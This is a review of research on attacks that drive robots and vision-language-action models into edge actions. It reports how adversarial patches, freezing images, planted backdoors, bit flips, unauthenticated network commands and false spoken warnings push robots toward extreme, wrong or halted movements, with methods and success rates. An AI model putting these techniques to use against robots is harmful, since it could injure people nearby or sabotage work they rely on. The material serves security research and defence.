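# Attacks on Robots and Embodied AI Agents Through Edge Cases in Their Action Space

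## Action spaces, their edges and who can attack them

An embodied AI agent is an AI system that controls a body, such as a robot arm, a legged machine, a drone or a household robot. Its action space is the set of all commands its control interface lets it issue, such as shifting the hand slightly, closing the gripper, setting a walking speed or stopping. Engineers usually design the action space for ordinary work, and most permitted actions are harmless most of the time. Edge actions are permitted actions that lie at a limit of their range, come up rarely, or are safe only in certain states or combinations. An attacker who can bring one about at a bad moment may damage the machine or its surroundings, or injure someone, even if every command follows the interface's rules.

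Research on these attacks has no settled name. It is variously called action manipulation, action-level backdoors, action freezing and semantic denial of service, and most of it appears in broader surveys of robot security. The attacks all target much the same components.

### From instruction to motor

Suppose someone asks a household robot arm to put a cup on a shelf. The camera image and the instruction go into a policy, the learned or programmed rule that maps what an agent observes to its next action. In many recent robots the policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The policy outputs a string of symbols or numbers in a format the designers chose, called the action representation, and software decodes the string into physical units. If the system has a validator, a component separate from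 the policy, it then accepts, changes or rejects the action. A controller converts the command into motor signals, and the motors, or actuators, move the arm. The camera takes a new picture and the loop repeats, so an error in one movement also changes the view on which the next movement depends.

*GOTT* (2026), a paper on dexterous robot hands, gives figures for one such chain in simulation. The software clips each raw output of the policy to the range from −1 to 1. For the hand's position, it then rescales the number so that 1 means 8 millimetres of travel or, for a rotation, 0.052 radians (about three degrees). It adds the result to the previous target and clamps the new target to the machine's physical limits. It repeats these steps ten times a second. A policy that always outputs the maximum along one axis therefore moves the hand at 8 centimetres per second without any number going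 out of range. Clipping and clamping ensure that the machine can carry out the command, but they don't account for objects in the hand's path, such as a wine glass.

Designers can place the boundary between policy and controller at different levels. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) puts motor torques or currents at the lowest level, joint positions above them, and the position and orientation of the hand at the top. Policies for handling objects rarely output torques, which are hard to learn. Hand positions are easier to relate to a camera image, but software must then calculate which joint angles reach them, and this calculation becomes numerically unstable in some arm postures. Joint commands avoid this problem, but the network must learn the arm's geometry itself.

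A command can also be absolute (go to this point) or a delta (move this far from here). In more than 13,000 runs on real robots, Feng and colleagues found that delta commands consistently did better, although delays and tracking errors can build up into drift. The choice also affects security, because a limit on deltas restricts how far one command can move the arm but not how far it can move over a hundred commands.

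### Four ways to write an action

A widely used action format for a single arm has seven numbers: three for shifting the hand, three for rotating it and one for the state of the gripper (*Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA*, 2026). Each shift or rotation is a degree of freedom, an independent way a command can move the hand. Because language models emit discrete symbols, designers of VLAs often divide the range of each number into 256 bins and give every bin its own action token. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an open-source VLA of that name, with bins spaced evenly between the 1st and 99th percentile of the movements in the training data. To make room for the new tokens, its developers overwrote the 256 least used tokens in the language model's vocabulary.

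The numeric limits of such an action space thus come from the demonstrations, not from the strength of the motors or the contents of the room. Seven numbers with 256 values each allow 256⁷ commands, about 7 × 10¹⁶, which is too many to try.

With simple binning, every string of tokens decodes to some movement. *OAT* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is not true of FAST, a popular method that compresses several actions into a shorter string. A policy might generate a string that has no valid decoding under FAST, and the robot's software can then fail. Compression also changes the movements themselves. *ActionPiece* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that even when a policy predicts exactly the right tokens, the robot performs the decoder's approximation, in which the small difference between two similar motions may shrink, grow or even change direction. Other VLAs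 output continuous values instead of tokens at execution time.

Many policies predict an action chunk, a sequence of several actions, from one observation. *Keypose or Dense?* (2026) compares ways to fill a chunk. Its policy predicts 50 steps, and the robot executes the first eight before querying the policy again. The system sends 20 commands per second, so if each step is one command, the eight steps take 0.4 seconds, and the policy receives no new camera image in that time.

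How far an error spreads through a chunk depends on what each step is measured from. If each step is a shift from the step before, an error in the first displaces all the rest. Feng and colleagues prove that the worst-case error then grows with the number of steps k, to roughly (2k + 1)/π times the error in the prediction, which is about five times for a chunk of eight steps and 32 times for a chunk of 50. If each step is a shift from the arm's position at the start of the chunk, the factor stays at one. Their proof concerns accidental noise, but the arithmetic is the same for an error an attacker introduces.

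A household robot may instead work from a menu of named skills with parameters. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses such plans from VirtualHome, a simulator of domestic chores. In one, the robot walks to the kitchen, grabs the detergent and pours it into the drinking glass. A planner, often a large language model, picks the skill and fills in the object, and other software works out the movements. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that such planners often write their output as structured text, such as JSON, which control modules then execute. The danger here comes mainly from combining a permitted skill, such as "pour", with a permitted object, such as detergent, rather than from the size of a number.

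Legged robots and drones commonly take speed commands. A walking robot might receive a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate, while an onboard controller moves its legs. A drone might also receive a climbing speed, and its controller runs the rotors. The same interface often accepts special commands. For example, the web interface used to steer Ghost Robotics' four-legged Vision 60 also accepts play, pause, stop and emergency stop, according to *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), a security advisory from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE.

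### Four kinds of edge

The simplest edge is a numeric limit, the highest or lowest value that a parameter is allowed to take. A household robot arm can wipe a bare table with the longest, fastest strokes its interface allows, but the same strokes may break a nearby vase or injure a child's hand. Attackers who can influence movement values may try to push them toward such limits.

Rare and special actions are another kind of edge. Stopping, releasing a grip and shutting down in an emergency are single commands with large effects, and demonstrations of ordinary chores may contain few examples of them. A care robot helping someone out of a chair should almost never stop halfway, yet the stop command is available throughout the lift. Designers also use a stop as the fallback action when a validator rejects an action or a monitor reports danger, so an attacker may be able to cause one by raising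 a false alarm.

In a risky combination, each action is unremarkable on its own. In an example from Altaweel and colleagues, a robot pours detergent into a drinking glass, puts the detergent back, and later pours the contents of the glass into the coffee maker. Filling a glass and filling a coffee maker are both routine. The harm depends on the robot using the same glass for both, and a long plan may include many harmless steps between the two actions.

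Finally, an action may be safe only in some states of the world. A robot clearing a desk can safely lift away a box, unless the box is holding up something heavy. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests this example and others like it in three versions of each scene: a safe one, a trap, and a control in which the heavy object stands next to its support, so that the layout looks just as odd but nothing can fall. Across five action policies, the trap layouts led to hazardous actions in 83.4% of cases on average. Every model completed at least 80% of its tasks in the safe layouts, and the action sequences in safe and trap scenes were nearly identical. Human evaluators recognised the hazards with high accuracy, so the scenes contained the information needed to identify them.

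These kinds overlap. A fast stroke is dangerous only when something fragile is near, so the danger depends on the state as well as the action's numeric values. In the coffee example, the robot creates the dangerous state through its own earlier action, while in the desk example someone else has set it up. A check on numeric ranges alone would miss the danger in both cases.

### What an attacker can control

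Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker can read the model's internal parameters. A grey-box attacker knows part of the system, such as the skill menu, and a black-box attacker can only supply inputs and watch what happens. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds system-level attackers, who can reach the robot's internal messages, network links or passwords. Physical distance also matters, because a printed patch or a sound works only from certain angles and ranges.

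An attacker can exploit the camera view in two ways. A designed patch or a beam of light can corrupt the image so that the model misreads the scene. An attacker can also use a printed sign, which the model may read correctly but mistakenly treat as an order. Better vision would help only against the first kind of attack.

A robot may rightly accept spoken commands, but Xing and colleagues describe attackers who inject voice or text commands to unlock doors or set off dangerous manoeuvres. An attacker with access to the room may not need words. In the *EnvTrap* experiment, Liu and colleagues allowed the attacker only to rearrange objects already there, with no access to the instruction, the model or the sensors.

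Other attackers act before the robot is switched on. By tampering with training data, they can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. DeGeurin (2026), in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, reported that computer scientists planted a backdoor in a robot's AI model and triggered it with a single code word. Attackers can also alter the stored model. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that changing three carefully selected bits in a VLA's memory shifted its output by about the size of a typical action, while 300 naively chosen changes barely moved it. The test measured the commands the model produced from recorded images, and selecting the bits requires detailed knowledge of the model.

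The command link is the most direct route of attack, because an attacker who controls it does not need to mislead the policy. In July 2026 INCIBE reported that anyone on the Vision 60's internal Wi-Fi network could steer the robot and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. A related flaw let an attacker disconnect the legitimate operator and block them from regaining control. INCIBE listed no fix. Such attacks used to require specialist knowledge of robot software. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cybersecurity AI*, a study of consumer machines such as robotic lawnmowers and window cleaners, that anyone with generative AI tools can now automate much of the work.

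Attacks that enter a robot's system at different points can produce the same action. An unwanted emergency stop might start with a forged network message, a spoken phrase or a doctored image. The remedies are, respectively, a login, a rule about whose voice the robot obeys, and more robust perception. Liu and colleagues base their survey on this distinction between entry point and action, and describe every attack by the first boundary it breaches, its technique, its path through the system and its final effect. For example, a sign that sends a robot the wrong way breaches the boundary between scenery and instructions, passes through the plan and the action interface, and ends in a movement.

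An attack can also fail anywhere along that path. The model may accept a malicious request that the robot lacks the skills to carry out, or the target may be out of reach. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend two versions of the attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack achieves its stated goal. One counts the plans that satisfy the attacker's goal, and the other counts the final physical states that do. Counting every request the model did not refuse as a success will overstate the physical danger.

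### What researchers have studied

The surveys divide the field differently. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, review more than 500 papers under five layers of capability: perception, cognition, planning, action and interaction, and agentic systems. Xing and colleagues sort weaknesses by whether they arise outside the robot, inside it, or from a combination of the two. Liu and colleagues use twelve attack surfaces. Their division is the most relevant to edge actions because it separates action interfaces from execution control.

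Action interfaces are where a model's output becomes something executable, whether code, skill calls, action tokens or action chunks. Execution control comes after them and covers trajectories, motor commands, stopping and freezing, safety shutdowns and the robot's availability. The survey assigns an attack primarily to execution control only if the attacker acts on these directly. A misleading instruction that causes a bad movement still counts as an attack through the user's instructions.

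The table gives the survey's counts up to 15 August 2026. One record can appear in several rows.

| Attack surface | Attack records (of 58) | Defence records (of 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Model, training data and supply chain | 16 | 12 |
| User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Context and memory | 2 | 2 |
| Signs, labels and screens in the scene | 10 | 5 |
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| World state and localisation | 4 | 8 |
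| Internal reasoning | 12 | 10 |
| Task planning | 17 | 22 |
| Action interfaces | 29 | 46 |
| Middleware and networks | 6 | 2 |
| Communication between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Execution control | 5 | 18 |

Action interfaces thus appear in half of the attack records and three quarters of the defence records, but few of these attacks start there. All 29 of the attack records carry at least one other code. Under the survey's rules for finding the first breached boundary, ten of the attacks enter through training data or the supply chain, ten through sensors, six through user instructions and two through the model's internal reasoning. Only one, an attack on messages between a language model and a robot, starts at the action interface or the network beside it. Most of the attacks pass through the interface or aim at it. That helps to explain why so many defences are placed there, since a check at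 the interface can catch a bad action whatever its origin.

The counts measure what researchers have chosen to study, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading them as levels of risk. VLAs are popular, and attacks on images and actions are comparatively easy to score on a benchmark. Networks account for only six of the 58 attack records and two of the 61 defence records. Yet 897 of the 1,134 assessed entries in a database of publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software are open to attack over a network or from nearby, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). A group of security researchers launched the database in December 2026. Of the 255 entries specific to robots, 167 can be exploited without a login or any action by the user, and only 127 have a confirmed fix. A disclosed weakness is not an attack, and many of these may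 never hurt anyone, but they suggest that someone who wants a robot to perform an edge action will often find it easier to send the command than to fool the model.

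## Pushing movement commands toward their limits

An attacker who can only put something in front of a robot's camera must change the camera image so that the policy picks a different movement. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) designed small coloured patches to do this in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. One of their attacks explicitly aims for the ends of the movement ranges, because they reasoned that larger robot actions usually mean more forceful motion, and so more danger. Several later studies use the paper's attacks as a baseline.

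### Aiming for the farthest bound

An attack on an image classifier usually succeeds if the classifier picks any wrong label. A VLA that uses action tokens also classifies, picking one of 256 bins for each degree of freedom, but its labels lie in order along a scale. On a range from −1 to 1, neighbouring bins differ by about 0.007. For the simulated hand in *GOTT*, where 1 stands for 8 millimetres, that would be about 0.06 millimetres. A patch that shifts every prediction to the next bin therefore makes every prediction wrong but barely changes the arm's movement.

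For each degree of freedom, Wang and colleagues chose as the wrong target value whichever end of the range is farther from the correct value. If the correct value is y and the range runs from y_min to y_max, the target is y_max when |y_max − y| ≥ |y_min − y|, and y_min otherwise. Suppose the range is −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.2. The upper end is 0.8 away and the lower end is 1.2 away, so the target is −1, roughly 154 bins from the correct one.

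This target changes during the task. When the arm should go left, the attack favours the strongest possible movement to the right, and a few steps later it may favour the strongest movement to the left. One fixed patch has to produce both, which is probably harder than pushing the arm in a constant direction.

To search for a patch, the researchers needed a measure that improves gradually. The bin that the model finally picks is a poor guide, because it stays the same until another bin overtakes it. They used the model's probabilities instead. Multiplying each bin's value by its probability and adding up the results gives the soft action, a weighted average of all the movements the model might output. The loss, the quantity that the search tries to reduce, is the squared distance between the soft action and the chosen end of the range, summed over the degrees of freedom under attack:

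L = Σ (y_soft − y_target)²

However, the robot carries out the most probable action, not the soft action. If a patch leaves 60% of the probability on 0.2 and shifts 40% to −1, the soft action falls to −0.28, but the model still picks 0.2. The patch has improved the loss without changing the arm's movement.

A separate score, normalized action discrepancy, is based on the movement the model actually outputs. It divides the deviation from the correct value by the largest possible deviation, then averages the result over the degrees of freedom under attack. In the example, the largest possible deviation is 1.2. An attacked output of −0.05 deviates by 0.25, so it scores 0.25/1.2, or about 21%. Only an output of −1 would score 100%. The direction of the deviation doesn't matter, so an output of 0.45 would also score about 21%.

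### Wrong directions and chosen values

The same paper contains two other attacks, designed to cause different kinds of error. The direction-based attack treats the three position commands as a vector. Its loss combines the cosine of the angle between the attacked and correct vectors, which is lowest when they point in opposite directions, with the inverse of the distance between them, which falls as that distance grows. Neither term refers to the ends of the command range. If the correct movement is 0.2 along one axis, an output of −0.2 minimizes the cosine, although the movement is the same size.

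The targeted attack pushes the model toward a value the attacker chose in advance. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues set this value to 0 for every degree of freedom they attacked. It is not entirely clear what 0 means, because the paper uses the same letter for bin labels and movement values. If 0 is a label, it could stand for the lowest bin, and the arm would make its largest negative movement at every step. If 0 is a movement value, it means no movement, since it lies in the middle of a range such as −1 to 1.

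The evidence suggests that the attack's target is no movement. The paper defines the target as a value between the lower and upper action bounds, and the recorded paths show the arm covering less distance along the attacked axis, whereas a constant push to the lowest bin should have carried it far to one side. The targeted attack is therefore close to the opposite of a push toward the limits. The gripper differs because it has only an open and a closed state, so a fixed value would hold it in one of them.

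### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Wang and colleagues tested four versions of OpenVLA in LIBERO, a simulation benchmark for robot arms. Each version had extra training on one of LIBERO's four task suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). The researchers ran each suite's ten tasks 50 times each, for 500 trials per suite. They placed the patch within the camera view but away from the robot and the objects, so it hid nothing relevant to the task. A run counted as a failure if the robot had not finished within the longest time in the training data.

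All three attacks are white-box. The researchers made one set of patches using the OpenVLA version for the Long suite and simulated images. They made another using the general OpenVLA model and BridgeData V2, a collection of 60,096 recordings of real robot arms. The paper calls the second setup "physical", but its main tests were also run in simulation. This setup shows how well a patch works on models and scenes other than those used to make it.

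For comparison, the researchers tested a patch of random noise and a generic attack, adapted from image classification, that only pushes the model away from the correct bin. The table gives average results for attacks on the three position commands.

| Patch | Discrepancy, patch from simulated images | Failure rate | Discrepancy, patch from real recordings | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 23.5% | not reported | 23.5% |
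| Random noise | not reported | 28.3% | not reported | 28.3% |
| Generic attack | 11.4% | 99.5% | 23.8% | 78.8% |
| Farthest bound | 17.9% | 100% | 27.7% | 100% |
| Direction-based | 14.5% | 89.7% | 26.9% | 70.7% |
| Targeted at 0 | not reported | 100% | not reported | 86.6% |

The random patch did little harm, so the failures come from the design of the patches, not from clutter in the image. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) later reran the attacks on OpenVLA with patches made only for the Spatial suite. Under the farthest-bound attack, the robot completed no tasks in any suite. The direction-based attack was again the weakest, but the robot's success rate under it was still no more than 10%.

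The targeted attack's success also depends on which command the attacker changes. With patches made from simulated images, holding any one of the three position commands at zero caused at least 99% of runs to fail on average, compared with 67.6% for the rotation about the x-axis. Many tasks hardly need that rotation, so losing it often makes no difference.

The researchers ran the physical test on a UR10e industrial arm with an over-the-shoulder webcam. In 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects, they reported an attack success rate above 43% for the farthest-bound patch. They described the resulting movements as erratic and a risk to people nearby, but did not report speeds, forces or collisions. They also gave no failure rate for the arm without the patch, so it is hard to say how many failures the patch caused.

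### Larger deviations and failed tasks

Aiming for the limits produced larger errors. When the researchers attacked only the command for movement along the x-axis, using simulated images, the generic attack produced a discrepancy of 14.1% and the farthest-bound attack produced one of 21.0%, but both attacks caused 99.8% of runs to fail. In the worked example, these discrepancies correspond to outputs of about 0.03 and −0.05 if the error is toward the far bound. Under either attack, the arm would nearly stand still when it should be moving forward at a moderate pace.

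The failure rate was already near 100%, so it could not show any further effect. The patches made from real recordings give a fairer comparison, because the generic attack caused only 78.8% of runs to fail, while the farthest-bound attack still reached 100%. The farthest-bound objective can therefore make a patch more reliable on unfamiliar models, though larger movements may not be the reason. In the same test, the direction-based attack had a higher discrepancy than the generic one (26.9% against 23.8%) but a lower failure rate (70.7% against 78.8%).

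The average output also stayed far from the limit. No single prediction can score above 100%, so an average of 21.0% means that at most 21% of predictions reached the farthest bound, and then only if all the others were exactly right. The highest average in the paper, 32.6% for the x-axis command with patches made from real recordings, allows at most about a third. The true shares are probably lower, because the unpatched model also makes errors, but the paper does not report its discrepancy. The averages also do not show whether the attack causes occasional violent movements or a steady moderate error, a difference that matters greatly for the safety of anyone standing beside the arm.

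A steady, moderate error is enough to ruin a task. The robot's hand may drift a little at every step and miss the cup, or move so slowly that it runs out of time. In some runs, Wang and colleagues saw the direction-based attack move the hand out of the camera's view, although the attack's objective does not require large commands. A failure rate near 100% is therefore strong evidence that a patch can stop a robot from working, but weak evidence that it can make a robot move dangerously fast.

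### Weaker attackers, newer models and real arms

The 2024 attacks assumed that the attacker had the model's parameters and plenty of recorded runs, and that the model produced its output as bins. Studies in 2026 relaxed each of these conditions, but none targeted the ends of the movement ranges. Most aimed to cause an ordinary movement in the wrong direction or at the wrong time.

One version of the attack in *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an extreme-action attack. *Tex3D* alters the surface colours of the object the robot has to handle, but not its shape. This version maximises the distance between the model's action and the action it would have produced with a normal object, so a larger deviation always scores better. The other version steers the gripper toward a different place through plausible movements that change from step to step. Both are white-box attacks.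 The table shows average failure rates in LIBERO.

| Model | Normal object | Largest deviation | Plausible wrong movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 76.0% | 79.3% |
| π0 | 4.6% | 71.8% | 73.3% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 69.3% | 71.2% |

OpenVLA-OFT is an improved version of OpenVLA, while π0 and π0.5 belong to a separate family that outputs continuous values. The newer models fail far less often in normal use and somewhat less often under attack, but they still fail in most attacked runs. In all four models, plausible wrong movements caused slightly more failures than the largest deviations (by 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points), so an attacker who wants a task to fail has no reason to prefer extreme movements. Chen and colleagues do not report how close the deviation-seeking version came to the limits.

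They also found that the effectiveness of flat patches depends heavily on viewpoint. The failure rate fell from 100% to 67.4% when they changed the camera angle and to 63.4% when they rotated the object. The coloured objects still caused failure rates of at least 80.8% under such changes. In 100 trials per task on a real Franka arm, the coloured objects caused failure rates of about 67%, compared with 41% to 51% for ordinary flat patches.

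Two studies changed the direction of movement but not its size. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026, a different team despite the names) examines what an attacker could do after seeing only the start of a run. The attacker still needs some information from inside the model, but must design the patch from the first 10 to 40 camera frames and cannot change it afterwards. The patch draws the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and bends the arm's path as sharply as possible. In the first frame with the patch, most movements turned by 30 to 60 degrees.

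Given 30 frames, the three attacks from 2024 caused between 44% and 64% of runs to fail, depending on the attack and the suite, while the new attack caused an average of 81.0% to fail. With ten frames, all the attacks were much weaker, and the farthest-bound attack caused 12.0% of runs in the Long suite to fail. The 2024 paper reports a higher failure rate, 46.3%, for the same suite with no patch, so the two studies evidently have different baselines and their failure rates are not directly comparable. On a real arm, a printed patch 18 centimetres square reduced success from 72% to 12% in one task and from 58% to 8% in another, with 50 trials in each condition.

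Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, placed a patterned ball with a radius of 3 centimetres in the workspace of a two-armed robot. Their black-box attack on two models, π0 and RDT, relied on the results of simulated runs. Because robots limit how fast they can move, the researchers chose to disturb the direction of movement rather than its size. Part of their objective rewards abrupt turns between one step and the next, up to a full reversal. A movement can score highly on this measure at any speed, so the attack tends to make the robot shake rather than lunge.

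Across 13 simulated tasks with a tidy table, average success fell from 75.1% to 36.4% for π0 and from 57.1% to 25.7% for RDT. With clutter and changing light, it fell to about 2% for both models, from much lower starting points of 35.4% and 33.5%. At most a small part of the drop can come from having an extra object on the table regardless of its pattern, because the least effective patterns in the study lowered success by only 8 to 12 percentage points. On real robot arms, average success over five tasks fell from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0 and from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT.

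Other attackers choose the action they want the robot to take. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses patches that look like ordinary pictures to steer a robot arm toward either staying still or moving forward. Neither target is necessarily an extreme value. The black-box version takes about 205,000 queries per patch by default, so the attacker needs long, largely unrestricted access to a copy of the model.

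With black-box patches made from simulated images, 86.0% of OpenVLA runs failed. The failure rate was 39.5% with an unaltered picture in the same place and 23.5% with no picture, so part of the effect comes from having any picture there. Han and colleagues therefore also counted how many of the robot's steps matched the attacker's chosen action. The share was 67.3% with the black-box patch and 25.0% without any patch, which is much better evidence of control than the failure rate alone. In a demonstration, a real Franka arm stopped when the printed patch came into view, resumed its task when the patch was gone, and stopped again when it returned.

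In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) set a harder goal, which is to make the robot complete a different task chosen by the attacker, such as picking up a watch when the user asked for a toy bee. Earlier attacks of this type took their target actions from recorded runs. But as the attack changes the robot's movements, the arm reaches positions that are not in the recordings, and the recorded actions no longer fit. Ye and colleagues repeatedly ran the attacked robot and worked out new target actions from the positions it reached, a process they call closed-loop optimization.

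Across five recent models, the method raised the attack success rate from 46.9% to 85.2% when the attacker could slightly alter the whole camera image, which in practice requires access to the camera feed. With patches the gain was much smaller, from 46.6% to 53.5%, and one model became slightly harder to redirect. On a real arm, the printed patch worked in 8 of 15 trials, against 4 of 15 for the older method, but this is too few trials to show a reliable difference. These rates look low beside the 100% failure in earlier work only because the robot must now do what the attacker wants, and dropping the toy bee would not count. The robot's movements are those of a normal household task. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, redirected robots in a similar way by slightly rewording the instruction.

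It is less clear how well a patch works on a model the attacker has never seen. Lu, Yu and colleagues designed a single patch for this purpose in *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) and reported that it worked across different models, tasks and viewpoints. When Wang, Xu and Li tested the method on OpenVLA, the robot completed no tasks. But Han and colleagues tested it on π0-FAST, a version of π0 that uses compressed action tokens, and found that it caused only 26.0% of runs to fail, compared with 20.8% for an ordinary picture. The 2024 attacks depend even more on one way of encoding actions. According to Wang, Xu and Li, they cannot be applied directly to the standard π0, which does not divide actions into bins.

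### A second arm in the picture

These attacks produce wrong movements more readily than extreme ones, possibly because of how the patches affect the model's view of the scene. Wang and colleagues noticed that some of their patches looked like the joints of a robot arm, although they had aimed only for large changes in the output. They suggested that OpenVLA had been trained on too few kinds of robot and camera position and had come to rely on the arm's appearance.

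Wang, Xu and Li tested this idea by examining the features that OpenVLA's vision component extracts from each part of the image. Under the farthest-bound attack, most of the change was at the patch, where the features came to resemble those of a robot. The researchers call this a "phantom robot". If the model perceives the arm as being where the patch is, its output may be a reasonable movement for an arm there. Such a movement would usually be of ordinary size, so a limit on range or speed would not block it. This would fit the moderate discrepancies in the 2024 results, although nobody has tested the link directly.

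The phantom also makes the attack detectable. A robot's joint sensors measure where its arm is without using the camera. Wang, Xu and Li use these readings to calculate where the arm should appear in the image, and compare that with where the model's visual features place it. A large gap indicates an attack, whatever the size of the movement that follows. In their tests on OpenVLA and π0, this check detected several kinds of patch and restored part of the lost performance, and patches designed to evade it were less disruptive. The check needs an accurately calibrated camera, and it would not help against an attacker who can also falsify the joint readings.

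## Making a robot stop or do nothing

Han and colleagues used one of their printed patches to keep a robot arm still, which is a simpler goal than steering it. Stopping is an unusual edge action because it is available in every state, so that people can halt the robot whenever they need to. Safety checks usually allow a stop, since they exist mainly to prevent dangerous movement. A stop usually causes only a delay, but it can injure someone if a car stops in fast traffic. The survey *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) classifies freezing as an attack that causes inaction rather than unsafe motion, and warns that inaction can be just as catastrophic in emergency response, human assistance or driving.

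An attacker can stop a robot by making the model output nothing, by raising a false alarm, or by placing harmless objects where a cautious planner will not route the robot past them. None of these methods has to overload the robot's computer, so a monitor that checks for unusually heavy computation could miss them. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that slow AI systems down by giving them extra work, treats this "denial of action" as a separate problem.

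### Images that freeze a model

A VLA that outputs action tokens needs a way to signal that it has finished. SpatialVLA and π0 use an end-of-sequence token, which closes the list of actions, while OpenVLA has a special token for doing nothing. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) altered camera images so that a model would output its stop or do-nothing token whatever the user asked for. This is a different team from the one behind the 2024 patches. The attack only works on models that output tokens, so the π0 result presumably concerns a version such as π0-FAST.

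This is a white-box attack, but the attacker cannot see or change the user's instruction. One altered image therefore has to work with many instructions, and the researchers searched for it on two levels. The inner level takes a set of sample instructions and swaps words for synonyms, looking for wordings that make the model least likely to freeze. The outer level adjusts the image so that the model freezes even with those wordings. The search alternates between the two:

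min over x′ of [ max over p* of Σ L(x′, p*) ], with |x′ − x| ≤ ε for every pixel value

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered image, and p* represents the reworded instructions. L is a loss that falls as the freezing token becomes more likely, and the sum runs over all the instructions. The limit ε was 4/255 in the main tests, so no colour value could change by more than four steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which most people would not notice.

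The table shows the share of altered images that froze each model, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Method | SpatialVLA | OpenVLA | π0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| One instruction | 20.1% | 17.0% | 2.5% | 13.2% |
| 20 varied instructions | 70.1% | 93.4% | 49.1% | 70.9% |
| 20 varied instructions with rewording | 73.3% | 95.4% | 59.8% | 76.2% |

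Most of the improvement came from using many varied instructions, which raised the average from 13.2% to 70.9%. The inner level added only about five percentage points, although it helped more with π0. It also produced some nonsensical rewordings, eventually turning "put the bowl on the scale" into "put the bowl on the see cable car".

Random noise never froze SpatialVLA or π0, so the attack's success on those models came from the design of its images. Noise did freeze OpenVLA in 8.3% of cases overall and 16.2% in the Spatial suite, so a small part of the attack's 95.4% success rate on that model may reflect a general tendency to do nothing when the picture is poor. Success also depended heavily on how much the attack could change each colour. On SpatialVLA, it almost never worked with a limit of one step, but it succeeded more than 95% of the time on average with a limit of eight.

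Wang and colleagues tested the attack only in simulation. The attack alters the whole image, so it requires access to the camera feed. The success rate measures how often images froze a model, not how often tasks failed or people were harmed.

Wang and colleagues argue that a freeze should last longer than a wrong movement because a moving arm often changes its camera view, which may stop the altered image from working, while a frozen arm keeps the same view. This is plausible, but people and shadows moving through a real room also change the view, and the study did not test whether a freeze would last through those changes. The best physical evidence is still Han and colleagues' demonstration with a printed patch.

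A frozen robot can also look as if it has finished its task or is waiting for the next one. A monitor for collisions or erratic movement would not detect the freeze, and staff may not step in for some time. A simple timer on unfinished tasks would reveal many freezes, but perhaps too late in a time-critical task.

### False alarms

Robots that take spoken instructions should also respond to shouted warnings. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) studies attacks that use false warnings. The attacker gets a few words of ordinary safety language into the robot's audio input, for instance through a nearby loudspeaker or a compromised transcription service, and needs no access to the model. Software transcribes the sound, and the language model that picks the robot's next action receives the text along with the camera image and the task. If the model stops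 the robot, it does what its designers would want in a real emergency.

The researchers simulated a household robot controlled by one of four models: Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL. At each decision, the model received a computer-generated picture of a room and chose from 25 actions, such as fetching an object, stopping, alerting a person or acknowledging a message. The researchers also compared seven system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. One is an ordinary prompt with no protection against false alarms, although they count all seven as defences.

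The paper's success rates vary widely because they cover different selections of its 15 phrases and seven prompts.

| Warnings and prompts | Trials that ended in a stop |
|---|---|
| One warning, all phrases and all prompts | 2.2% to 14.0%, depending on the model and the input route |
| One warning, all phrases, ordinary prompt | 9.6% to 40.4% |
| One warning, five strongest phrases, ordinary prompt | 45.0% to 84.0%, depending on the model |
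| Three different warnings, six strongest phrases | 79.2% to 98.3%, depending on the model |

The highest success rate, 98.3%, came from giving one model, Gemini-3-Flash, three different warnings at the same decision. It is the only success rate that *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* quotes for this attack. In their introduction, Steinberg and Gal attribute the figure to longer conversations, but the highest rate they report for those is 87.0%, for Qwen3-VL. A single false warning chosen without knowledge of the model would fail most of the time. Still, the models stopped in less than 0.5% of trials without a warning, so even the lowest rates in the table show a real effect.

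Excessive caution from safety training does not seem to explain this weakness, at least in Qwen3-VL. Steinberg and Gal tested a version of the model whose safety training a developer had removed, and it stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the normal model. The model's weakness seems to come from a general tendency to follow instructions.

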